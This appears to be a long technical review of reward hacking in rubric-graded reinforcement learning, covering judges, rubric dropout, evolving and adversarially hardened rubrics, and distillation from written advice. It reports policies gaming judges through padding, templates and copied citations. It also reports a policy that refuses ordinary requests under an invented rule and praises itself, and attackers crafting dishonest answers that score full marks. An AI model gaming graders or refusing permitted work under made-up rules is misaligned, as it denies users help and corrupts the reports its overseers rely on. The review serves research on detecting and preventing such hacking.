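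In all four runs, the gap followed the reference reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked in mid-training under the weak judges and kept moving towards zero until the end under the strong judges. Its peak always came within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. In the medical runs with weak judges, across three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have given up at most 0.13 points out of 100 of reference reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's highest score. The difference is small because these policies had not declined very far, but stopping earlier would also save computation.

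Wang and colleagues instead look for signs of hacking in the training records. They use an AI agent that reads prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from different stages of training, but isn't shown the separate bonus or the name of the bias. The agent compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how common the suspected feature is, and narrows down the training step at which it began to spread.

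The best version found hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when the hacking began fell within the researchers' plausible range in four runs and missed by five or six steps in the other two. General-purpose coding agents also found the hacking every time but dated it less accurately. A simpler monitor that examined 16 checkpoints one by one missed the hacking in half of the runs. A single warm closing is unremarkable, so the problem becomes visible only when nearly every response has one.

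The agent was better at estimating when the hacking began than at describing it. In the HealthBench run with the warm tone, it estimated step 75, which was seven steps late, but it described the problem as padding with commentary about the response. The test included only the six runs with hacking and left out the two without it, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

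### Policies that fool the reference judge too

The researchers tested these methods against reference scores they trusted. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the reference judge also failed. They used GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud's strong training judge, as the reference and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.

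With every judge that scored immediately, the training judge's score approached the maximum while the reference judge's score fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but the policies trained on its scores still hacked the judge.

With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the reference score rose along with the training score, but the higher scores did not mean better responses. A Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule and praise its own answer. All of the more than 100 responses the researchers inspected followed this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B gave such responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this behavior.

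The same policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 judged, compared with 85.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5. The policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower, so the outcome depends partly on the model being trained.

Agreement with the reference judge on ordinary responses did not predict these results. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with it slightly less (85.9) than the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately (87.8). The reasoning judge may have picked up the reference judge's weaknesses as well as its standards by imitating its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that imitation, the policies hacked those judges but could not fool GPT-OSS-120B.

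Mahmoud and colleagues' study is better protected against this failure because its reference judges come from three companies and check specific criteria. Its medical runs were also shorter, ending at around step 475, while the reference score in Liu's experiments began to climb steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Steps in the two studies are not directly comparable, but if a strong judge works well in a short run, that is limited evidence that it would hold up in a longer one.

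### Gaps in the rubric

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward a worse response if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the untrained model with the final policy from the strong medical run. When the reference judges had the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent. They also rated both on a scale from 1 to 7:

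| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Overall quality fell less with a stronger training judge, but it still fell. In an analysis of all four runs, it dropped by 2.26 points with the weak medical judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it dropped by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

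The self-internalization gap does not detect this problem. It measures progress towards what the policy would write with the rubric, and in the runs with the strong judge that progress continued to the end. HealthBench scores can also be misleading, because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics. The policy trained with the strong judge improved on it by about ten points out of 100, yet on HealthBench prompts the judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model in 57 per cent of the cases that both ways of judging could decide.

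Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2 per cent of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a specific fact, three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and 8.6 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer could be false, too long or irrelevant. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a rubric written by a language model lacked a factual check, so a response with an error could earn full marks.

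During the strong medical run, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given prompt, responses that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones. Meeting more avoidance criteria was not associated with length.

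This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues stress, because they did not change the balance of the rubrics and train again. Their figures also show almost no association between meeting presence criteria and the proportion of false claims. The longer responses seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. The factual correctness scale counted errors, so a longer answer would lose points even if its claims were no less reliable.

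Even the judges without a rubric had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate response. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it works against the kind of response that the training produced. No doctors or patients took part in the comparison, so the size of the reversal depends on whether they would also rate long answers lower.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a later study with different models, found the same reversal in medicine. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which covered whether the response made the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'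 criteria for that case. One of those criteria was that the referral should not be buried in text.

The reversal did not occur in every domain. Two judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model in medicine, but both almost always preferred the trained one in writing and usually did in dialogue. In science they disagreed completely. Because judges tend to favor longer answers, their preference in writing is only modest evidence of better prose, but it does show that the medical results don't automatically apply to essays and stories.

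The researchers attribute much of the medical damage to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for a missed decision with easier points elsewhere. To test this before any training, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

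They then trained policies on the same criteria, word for word, but gave credit only when all the criteria in a group were met. This recovered a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost nothing, so length may be more a symptom than a cause. How a rubric combines its criteria matters as well as what it leaves out.

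## Can better judges and rubrics stop the exploitation?

A stronger training judge gives undeserved credit less often, but it costs more to run and cannot penalise faults the rubric leaves out. Several groups have instead changed the rubric, either before or during training. Their policies still learn from a single score, so these methods are fairer to compare with written guidance than RL with a fixed rubric and a cheap judge.

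### Dropping criteria at random

Training rubrics often repeat generic criteria, such as "well-organized", from prompt to prompt. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion everywhere, whatever the content. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that such shortcuts take hold because the same criteria earn credit at every training step. Their method removes a random part of each rubric from the reward and makes a new selection at the next step:

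R = Σ m·w·g / Σ m·w

As before, w is a criterion's weight and g is the judge's verdict. The new term m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. At least three criteria count at every step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria because GRPO compares them with one another. The judge still assesses the whole rubric in one call.

Suppose three of the wellness disclaimer's six criteria are dropped, leaving caution about professional advice (5), the limit on liability (4) and clear language (3). Response A now scores 0 because it met only the explicit disclaimer and the non-clinical statement, and B scores 0.75. If the next selection keeps the explicit disclaimer, the non-clinical statement and clear language, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0. Only D, which met all six criteria, gets full marks both times.

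More generally, if each criterion drops out independently with probability f, a response's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which GRPO's standardisation cancels. The dropout also adds noise with variance f(1 − f) Σ(w·δ)², where w is a criterion's weight and δ is the response's verdict on that criterion minus the group's average verdict. For example, two responses might each lead by 6 points, one through a single criterion and the other by one point on each of six. With f at 50 per cent, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the training signal less consistent for a shortcut that satisfies one criterion than for a broad improvement.

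Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It may not fully work against templates, because each prompt gets its own random selection of criteria. A template that satisfies a criterion common to all prompts therefore still earns credit on about half of the prompts at every step.

The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical prompts and, in separate runs, on scientific prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses to new prompts. The medical prompts came from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and the scientific ones from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 per cent.

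The table gives the average reference scores, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600:

| Test and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
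| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The paper's headline gains, up to 3 per cent on HealthBench-Hard and 7 per cent on ResearchQA, are percentage-point differences from this table. The HealthBench-Hard gain is fragile, because when the team repeated the 4B run with half the criteria dropped, the score averaged 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The ResearchQA gain also comes from single runs, but the 8B policy improved by a similar amount at both dropout rates.

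Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria. They tested five rates on the 8B medical policy. Dropping 20 to 50 per cent raised the score by 0.4 to 2.0 points, while dropping 60 per cent lowered it by 0.5, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer. All these differences are smaller than the 3.1-point gap between the two identical 4B runs, so the best rate remains uncertain.

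Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy lost 21.5 points after its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8. A developer who stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have kept a score ten points higher than the dropout run's later average, so dropout is most useful when the developer does not know when to stop training.

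Dropping criteria did seem to preserve substance. On ResearchQA, the reference judge accepted 55.9 per cent of the criteria asking for a comparison with half the criteria dropped, against 41.9 per cent without dropout. For criteria asking for an example, the shares were 63.4 and 59.5 per cent. Late in training without dropout, every science response ran to the length limit, and much of the text consisted of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

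Some rubrics state the same requirement several times, which makes independent dropout less effective. One medical rubric, for a question about the age at which children get a particular elbow injury, has three criteria about the upper age limit. At a rate of 50 per cent, independent dropout removes all three only one time in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of domain and model size. The largest difference was for the 4B medical policy, but independent dropout had scored 1.1 points higher there in an earlier pair of runs.

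The team also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most. This lowered the 8B model's medical score to 27.0, below the 28.2 from ordinary training. They suggest that the weighting concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Dropout works against false credits that a policy can collect repeatedly from the same criteria. It cannot fill gaps in the rubric, so if no criterion penalises irrelevant material, a random selection of them won't either. The reference judge also graded against rubrics, so these results don't show whether a reader without one would prefer the responses.

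### Adding criteria during training

Closing such gaps requires new criteria, which the policy's own responses can suggest. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility still gets all 9 points, and the rubric's writer could hardly have anticipated that remark.

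At each training step, the method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the responses against the old and new criteria, and the weighted sum of the grades becomes the reward.

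Rezaei and colleagues justify this by bounding the error in the policy's update. The update based on the rubric differs from the update based on true quality by at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the policy. The proof assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, so the bound does not cover errors caused by the judge giving credit wrongly.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with human-written rubrics. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 30.0 per cent before training to 46.4 with the fixed rubrics and 55.0 with the added criteria. Much of this gain came from longer answers. After a correction for length, the win rates were 28.2, 28.0 and 30.4 per cent, so the fixed rubrics produced no gain and the added criteria's advantage over them shrank from 8.6 points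 to 2.4. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the added criteria raised accuracy from 36.2 to 38.1 per cent.

Comparing responses seems to matter when deriving criteria. When o3-mini derived criteria from one response at a time, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 33.6 per cent, below the untrained model's 34.7. Some criteria from the paired version, such as avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration", address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found between including content and avoiding faults. The benchmark results don't count false credits, so they are only indirect evidence about hacking.

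*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses evolving rubrics for deep research, in which a model searches for sources and writes a long answer with citations. A policy can exploit a reward for accurate citations by copying retrieved text word for word. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers and search results and writes positive criteria for useful findings and negative ones for exploits such as copying. The method then discards criteria on which all responses score the same and keeps a limited number of those on which scores differ most.

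Training without the evolving criteria lowered the average score across three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The method did not need a strong judge. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, to write the criteria and judge the answers, the average over four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 when they used the OpenAI models. These benchmarks also use rubrics, so they can miss the same faults as the reward.

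The rule for selecting which criteria to keep resembles the reweighting that did badly in the dropout experiments, because both favor criteria on which responses differ. DR Tulu may avoid the problem by also writing criteria that penalize the exploits. The comparison removed both the new criteria and the selection rule, so it can't separate their effects.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Evolving rubrics address an exploit only after the policy has produced it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for exploits in advance. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt alone. An attacker then tries to write a response that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. If the judge gives the response full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect, a repair agent revises the rubric. The method keeps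 the revision only if the response now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

For the wellness disclaimer, an attacker might write a response that meets all six criteria but tells a user in an acute crisis to wait for the next appointment. The repair would add a criterion about emergencies or make an existing one specific enough to catch the error. The method addresses missing criteria and vague ones that a judge too readily marks as met.

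The researchers first tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics favored the better response 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 for the best competing method and 70.1 for the initial rubrics. It mattered that the attacker wrote out a deliberately flawed response. Accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects, and to 72.8 when it wrote a response to satisfy the rubric without a deliberate defect. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one of the test suites, so the gain didn't come from longer checklists.

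In RL on 2,000 prompts with three policy models, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. A competitor led slightly in the other two, both raw win rates for the 7-billion-parameter policy, but RubricArmor led once the benchmarks corrected for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less hacking, which is fair because they did not track a training judge against a reference judge as the policies trained. The same language model also played all the agents, so a defect it can't recognise would remain after every round.

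*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily rubrics generated by models fail under attack. Each of its 169 tasks pushes the model towards a conclusion that the supplied evidence doesn't support, so an honest answer has to state that the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents include no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated this missing evidence as evidence of no effect, so an answer of "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100 and the honest answer scored 36.

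For each task, a certificate lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The model that writes the rubric doesn't see the certificate. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and tries to write the answer that will score highest. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades that answer, and Opus 5 checks the answer against the certificate. A rubric counts as exploited if the answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as a fixed honest answer.

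Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks, and the attacker exploited between 8 and 26 per cent of each model's rubrics. Stronger models generally wrote safer rubrics, though Opus 5, which had the lowest rate, was also the attacker and the checker. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36 to 98 per cent. The attacker exploited none of the rubrics written from the certificates, but their writer already knew which claims were dishonest.

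A general warning to reward faithful use of evidence helped somewhat. On the difficult tasks, it lowered the rate from 36 to 22 per cent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67 to 49 per cent for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing three models.

The rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the checker, Opus 5 found 15 exploits, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 30 and GPT-5.6-sol found 34. The attacker was also a prompted model that could read the rubric, while a policy in training has to find a weakness by chance through its own responses. The benchmark therefore measures how vulnerable rubrics are, not how often a policy would exploit them during RL.

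### Improving the score or replacing it

Much of this work already relies on written feedback. In online elicitation, o3-mini describes how two responses differ, and RubricArmor's agents explain what is wrong with a flawed answer. But this text is only used to change the criteria. The policy still receives a single score, which EL does not use.

A comparison between EL and RL with a fixed rubric can therefore mix the effect of the feedback's form with the effect of its content. The coach may give advice that the rubric lacks, such as suggesting that the disclaimer end with an offer to adapt the text. Adding the coach's advice to the RL judge's criteria would come closer to testing the effect of form alone.

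How much a policy hacks depends on the criteria behind the score, not only on its scalar form. In science, dropout reduced both the late decline and the false credits while the reward remained a scalar. Written guidance would not necessarily remove the fault in the ivermectin example, because a coach that followed the same rubric might well advise the policy to answer "0.0%".

These results also don't rule out the single score as a cause of the exploitation. Policies trained with dropout still got worse, and none of these studies changed the form of the feedback while keeping its content the same. A single score could make exploitation easier because it reinforces the whole response when one shortcut raises the score.

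## How does written guidance change a model's weights?

In Experiential Learning, the coach's advice changes the student's weights through a teacher model. The student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities and never reads the advice itself.

### From response to advice

Ye and colleagues train on batches of 256 user prompts. The student answers each prompt eight times, which makes 2,048 responses per update. The three epochs take about 88 updates. For each response, the coach receives the user's prompt, the response and the prompt's rubric, but not the other seven responses.

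The coach first assesses and scores the response as the judge would. It is also instructed to write "general, high-level, widely applicable insights" for similar tasks, with reusable strategies rather than details of the response. The coach writes these insights in a marked part of its reply. The training program keeps only that part and does not use the score.

The student's disclaimer for the wellness app opens by stating that the app's information and services "are for general informational and educational purposes only". The coach's first piece of advice is to "lead with explicit negations", such as "does not establish" and "is not a substitute". The disclaimer already uses both phrases further down. It also already includes a referral to a licensed provider, which the coach recommends after every limitation. Much of the advice therefore generalises from what the student did well, and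 the clearest correction is to put the negations first.

The program puts this advice before the user's request and asks the teacher to solve the problem using it. The program then feeds the teacher the student's disclaimer as though the teacher had written it, instead of having the teacher write its own. At every position, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token. The teacher is not given the rubric or the coach's analysis and score.

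### The loss

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average gap between the two models:

L(θ) = E [ (1/T) Σₜ KL( p(· | x, sₜ) ‖ q(· | e, x, sₜ) ) ]

Here θ stands for the student's weights, x for the user's prompt and T for the number of tokens in the response. At position t, sₜ is the part of the response that the student has already written. The student's probabilities for the next token are p, which depends on θ, and the teacher's are q. Both models have x and sₜ, but only the teacher has the advice, e. The dot stands for every token in the vocabulary, and E for the average over prompts and over responses that the student writes with its current weights. KL is the reverse KL divergence at one position:

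KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

The sum runs over the possible next tokens v. To save computation, Ye and colleagues include only the 256 tokens with the highest probability under the student.

When training begins, the student and the teacher have identical weights, so any difference between their probabilities comes from the teacher's prompt. If the advice didn't change the teacher's probabilities, the loss would be zero and the student would learn nothing. After training, the student answers from the user's request alone, without a coach, rubric or advice.

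### One position in the disclaimer

Suppose the student has written "The information and services provided by the app are" and only three tokens can follow. The student gives "for" a probability of 0.6, "not" 0.3 and "intended" 0.1. The teacher has read the advice to lead with negations, and it gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) The divergence is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.1) = 0.42 − 0.21 + 0 = 0.21

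in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

A language model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The direction of an update is easiest to see in the logits. To reduce the divergence, training changes the logit of token v in proportion to p(v) · (KL − log [p(v)/q(v)]). The table compares this with GRPO for two of the advantages from the earlier disclaimer example, assuming that the student went on to write "for":

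| Token | Student | Teacher | Push from EL | Push from GRPO, advantage 0.15 | Push from GRPO, advantage −0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.29 | +0.06 | −0.34 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.27 | −0.05 | +0.26 |
| intended | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.09 |

EL pushes "for" down and "not" up. "Intended" rises slightly, even though both models give it the same probability, because it takes up some of the probability that "for" loses. It returns to 0.1 as the other two approach the teacher's values. If a single step changed the logits by these amounts, the student's probabilities would become 0.475, 0.417 and 0.108, and the divergence would fall from 0.21 to 0.08. Real steps are far smaller, and they change weights that every position shares.

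GRPO's update depends on the whole response's score. With an advantage of 0.15, it makes "for" more likely, although the advice favors "not". With an advantage of −0.86, it happens to change the probabilities in the same directions as EL, but only because the response scored badly. It makes "for" less likely, and the alternatives gain in proportion to the probability they already had. GRPO's changes would be the same if the teacher had preferred "intended" to "not".

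The two methods also differ at positions that need no correction. If both models gave "licensed" a probability of 0.9 after "consult with a" and agreed on every other possible next token, EL would make no correction there. GRPO would still apply the same advantage, 0.15 or −0.86, as in the rest of the response. If the disclaimer ends without an offer to adapt the text, the advice to make one can lower the teacher's probability for the token that ends the response, so the correction falls where the offer is missing.

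A student trained with reverse KL is slow to learn something it almost never does. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.3, with the other tokens keeping their relative proportions, the upward push is only about 0.006. A token outside the student's top 256 gets no direct push from the teacher. EL is therefore better suited to making an occasional good behavior common than to introducing a new one.

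### Fixed and updated teachers

By default, the teacher is always the original model with advice in its prompt, which limits how far training can move the student. Once the student writes disclaimers the way the original model does with the advice in its prompt, further training on the same kind of advice has little effect.

In the iterative version, the student at the end of each epoch becomes the teacher for the next. The new teacher has already learned from some of the advice and is given more, so the student's target changes each epoch. With Qwen3-8B as both student and coach, this raised the score on held-out prompts from 80.0 to 80.7 out of 100. But because the original model no longer kept the student from drifting, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell to 74.9 per cent, compared with 83.1 with the fixed teacher and 83.5 before training.

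Ye and colleagues recovered part of this loss by adding one general prompt for every four training prompts. On the general prompts, the teacher was the original model without any advice, so the student learned to keep answering them as before. IFEval accuracy rose to 79.9 per cent, and the score stayed at 80.7.

Updating the teacher at every step is riskier. In the group's earlier experiments with on-policy context distillation, Ye and colleagues trained a model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. The model solved 53.9 per cent of the puzzles with a frozen teacher and only 18.8 per cent when the teacher changed along with the student. Training was also less stable in the second case, which they attribute to the high variance from a constantly changing teacher.

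### The cost relative to RL

In both methods, most of the time goes to writing responses and getting feedback on them. EL also runs the teacher over each response and compares the probabilities. Ye and colleagues describe this extra work as small by comparison but give no timings. The coach also writes more than the judge. For the disclaimer, the advice adds about 160 words to an analysis the judge would also have written.

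EL could require less compute than GRPO for generating responses. GRPO needs several responses to each prompt because it compares their scores, while the EL loss is defined for a single response. The experiments used eight responses per prompt for both methods, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how well EL would work with fewer.

### Where the method comes from

Training a model to behave as if it had read a text is an older idea than EL. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless, but the prompt took up space in the context window and used computation every time. They fine-tuned the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it had given with it, and called this context distillation. They also suggested repeating the process, which they compared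 to loading the model with a long-term memory. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the technique to abstract instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

Other researchers had models learn from their own attempts without changing any weights. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites Reflexion (2023), which prompts a model to reflect on its past failures before it tries again, and ExpeL (2024), which extracts insights from past attempts and stores them in an external memory. The lessons from both methods help the model only while they are in its prompt.

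*On-Policy Context Distillation*, the first paper in the Microsoft series, combined the two lines of work. Ye and colleagues had a model attempt problems and list general lessons without seeing the answers. They then distilled the list into a student model's weights, using text the student wrote itself. One task was Frozen Lake, a game in which the player has to work out the rules by playing and cross a small grid without falling into a hole. Qwen3-1.7B won 6.3 per cent of games before training, 20.2 per cent with the lessons in its prompt, and 26.5 per cent after distillation, without the lessons in its prompt.

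The lessons did not have to be entirely right. One lesson in the paper describes the holes as walls, which is false but still implies that the player should avoid them. The older form of context distillation, which trains on text that the teacher writes, reached 22.9 per cent. The on-policy version's advantage over it is uncertain, because results varied by several points between sets of lessons and the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best test accuracy.

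The second paper, by Dong and colleagues, turned this into a cycle in which the model plays, extracts lessons, absorbs them and plays again. In the result most relevant to EL, Qwen3-1.7B won 31.1 per cent of Frozen Lake games after training on lessons from its own play, but 22.7 per cent after training on lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B. The larger model's strategies may have been too difficult for the smaller one to follow. EL also bases its advice on the student's own responses, even when a stronger model such as GPT-4o is the coach.

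In these two papers, the lessons came from earlier problems or games, and the student then trained on other text. EL writes new advice about each response and uses it to correct that response. A rubric makes this possible by letting the coach assess text that has no right answer, such as an essay or a disclaimer, but it also creates a difficulty that the earlier methods largely avoided.

### Advice written in hindsight

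The coach reads the whole disclaimer before it writes advice, and the teacher then uses that advice to assess the disclaimer's first words. The advice may therefore respond to something in the last paragraph, which did not exist when the student generated "for". Ye and colleagues do not analyse this, but some of its consequences can be worked out from the loss.

The simplest case is one in which the advice does not depend on the token under assessment. The student then faces several teachers at the same position, each with different advice, and has to find one set of probabilities that suits them all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-OPD*, proved what the best compromise is:

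average of KL(p ‖ qₑ) = KL(p ‖ g) − log Z

Here qₑ is the teacher with advice e, and g is the normalised geometric mean of these teachers. With two equally likely pieces of advice, g is the square root of the product of the two teachers' probabilities for each token, divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The student can reduce the first term to zero by matching g. The second term, −log Z, measures how much the teachers disagree, and changing the student cannot reduce it.

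Suppose half the coach's advice is to lead with negations, and the teacher gives "for", "not" and "intended" probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, as before. The other half is to open with what the app offers, and the teacher gives 0.83, 0.10 and 0.07. For "not", the square root of 0.6 × 0.10 is 0.245, and dividing by Z, which is 0.83, gives 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.60 for "for" and 0.10 for "intended". These are the probabilities the student started with. Either teacher alone would have changed them, but the two together leave them unchanged, and the student cannot reduce its loss below 0.19. If all the advice had been to lead with negations, the student could have matched the teacher and brought the loss to zero.

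A geometric mean also lets any single teacher make a token very unlikely by giving it a low probability. If one of two teachers gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.024 before rescaling, while an ordinary average would be 0.30. The student therefore keeps a habit only if that habit is reasonably likely under nearly all the advice its responses receive.

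*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives an extreme example of hindsight that cannot be taught. A response is a series of coin flips, and it is correct only if they all land the same way. The student flips a fair coin, so with ten flips it succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time. The teacher reads the student's finished series and repeats its last flip at every position, so it always succeeds. But the last flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, whatever came before it. Averaged over many series, the teacher therefore gives heads and tails equal probability at every position, as the student already does, so training changes nothing. The proof uses forward KL, for which the best student is the ordinary average of the teacher's distributions. By symmetry, the geometric mean gives the same result, as long as the teacher gives both outcomes some probability.

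In EL, the advice depends on the student's choice of token. For example, the coach may recommend negations after a disclaimer that opens with "for", and a friendlier start after one that opens with "not". The geometric mean can still describe the target of a single update if the update treats the sampled responses and their advice as fixed. But each update changes what the student writes, which changes the advice and therefore the target. If the coach mainly corrected the latest responses, it could push the student back and forth.

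General advice reduces both problems. "State limitations before capabilities" is sound for nearly any disclaimer, so the coach can give the same advice regardless of which word the student chose, and the advised teachers will tend to agree. A correction such as "the third sentence repeats the second" applies to one response and would be wrong for another response to the same prompt. It also gives the teacher little information about how the first sentence should begin. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, takes from robotics the related rule that extra information for a teacher is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will perceive in use. A student can infer from a request for a disclaimer that limitations belong near the start, but it can't infer a mistake it hasn't yet made.

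Several experiments are relevant to this argument, though none tests it directly. When Ye and colleagues gave the teacher the student's response together with the coach's full assessment, training diverged within a few steps. Feng and colleagues gave the teacher the student's finished answers to competition mathematics problems, along with reference solutions. Access to the answers raised the student's average score only from 42.8 to 43.4. When they also trained the teacher to use the answers, the score rose to 48.4. EL does not train its teacher, so it relies on the coach to turn hindsight into something the student can use. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) similarly compresses what happened later in an agent's run into feedback on each turn, so the teacher never reads the raw record.

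The most direct evidence that general advice transfers better comes from *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which used RL to train two coaches and left the model they advised unchanged. One coach was rewarded when its advice helped on the same problem, and the other when its advice helped on different problems. On Frozen Lake and Sokoban, the second coach's advice was far more useful on new boards. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, where the problems share few hidden rules. The advised model read the advice in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether distillation would preserve the benefit.

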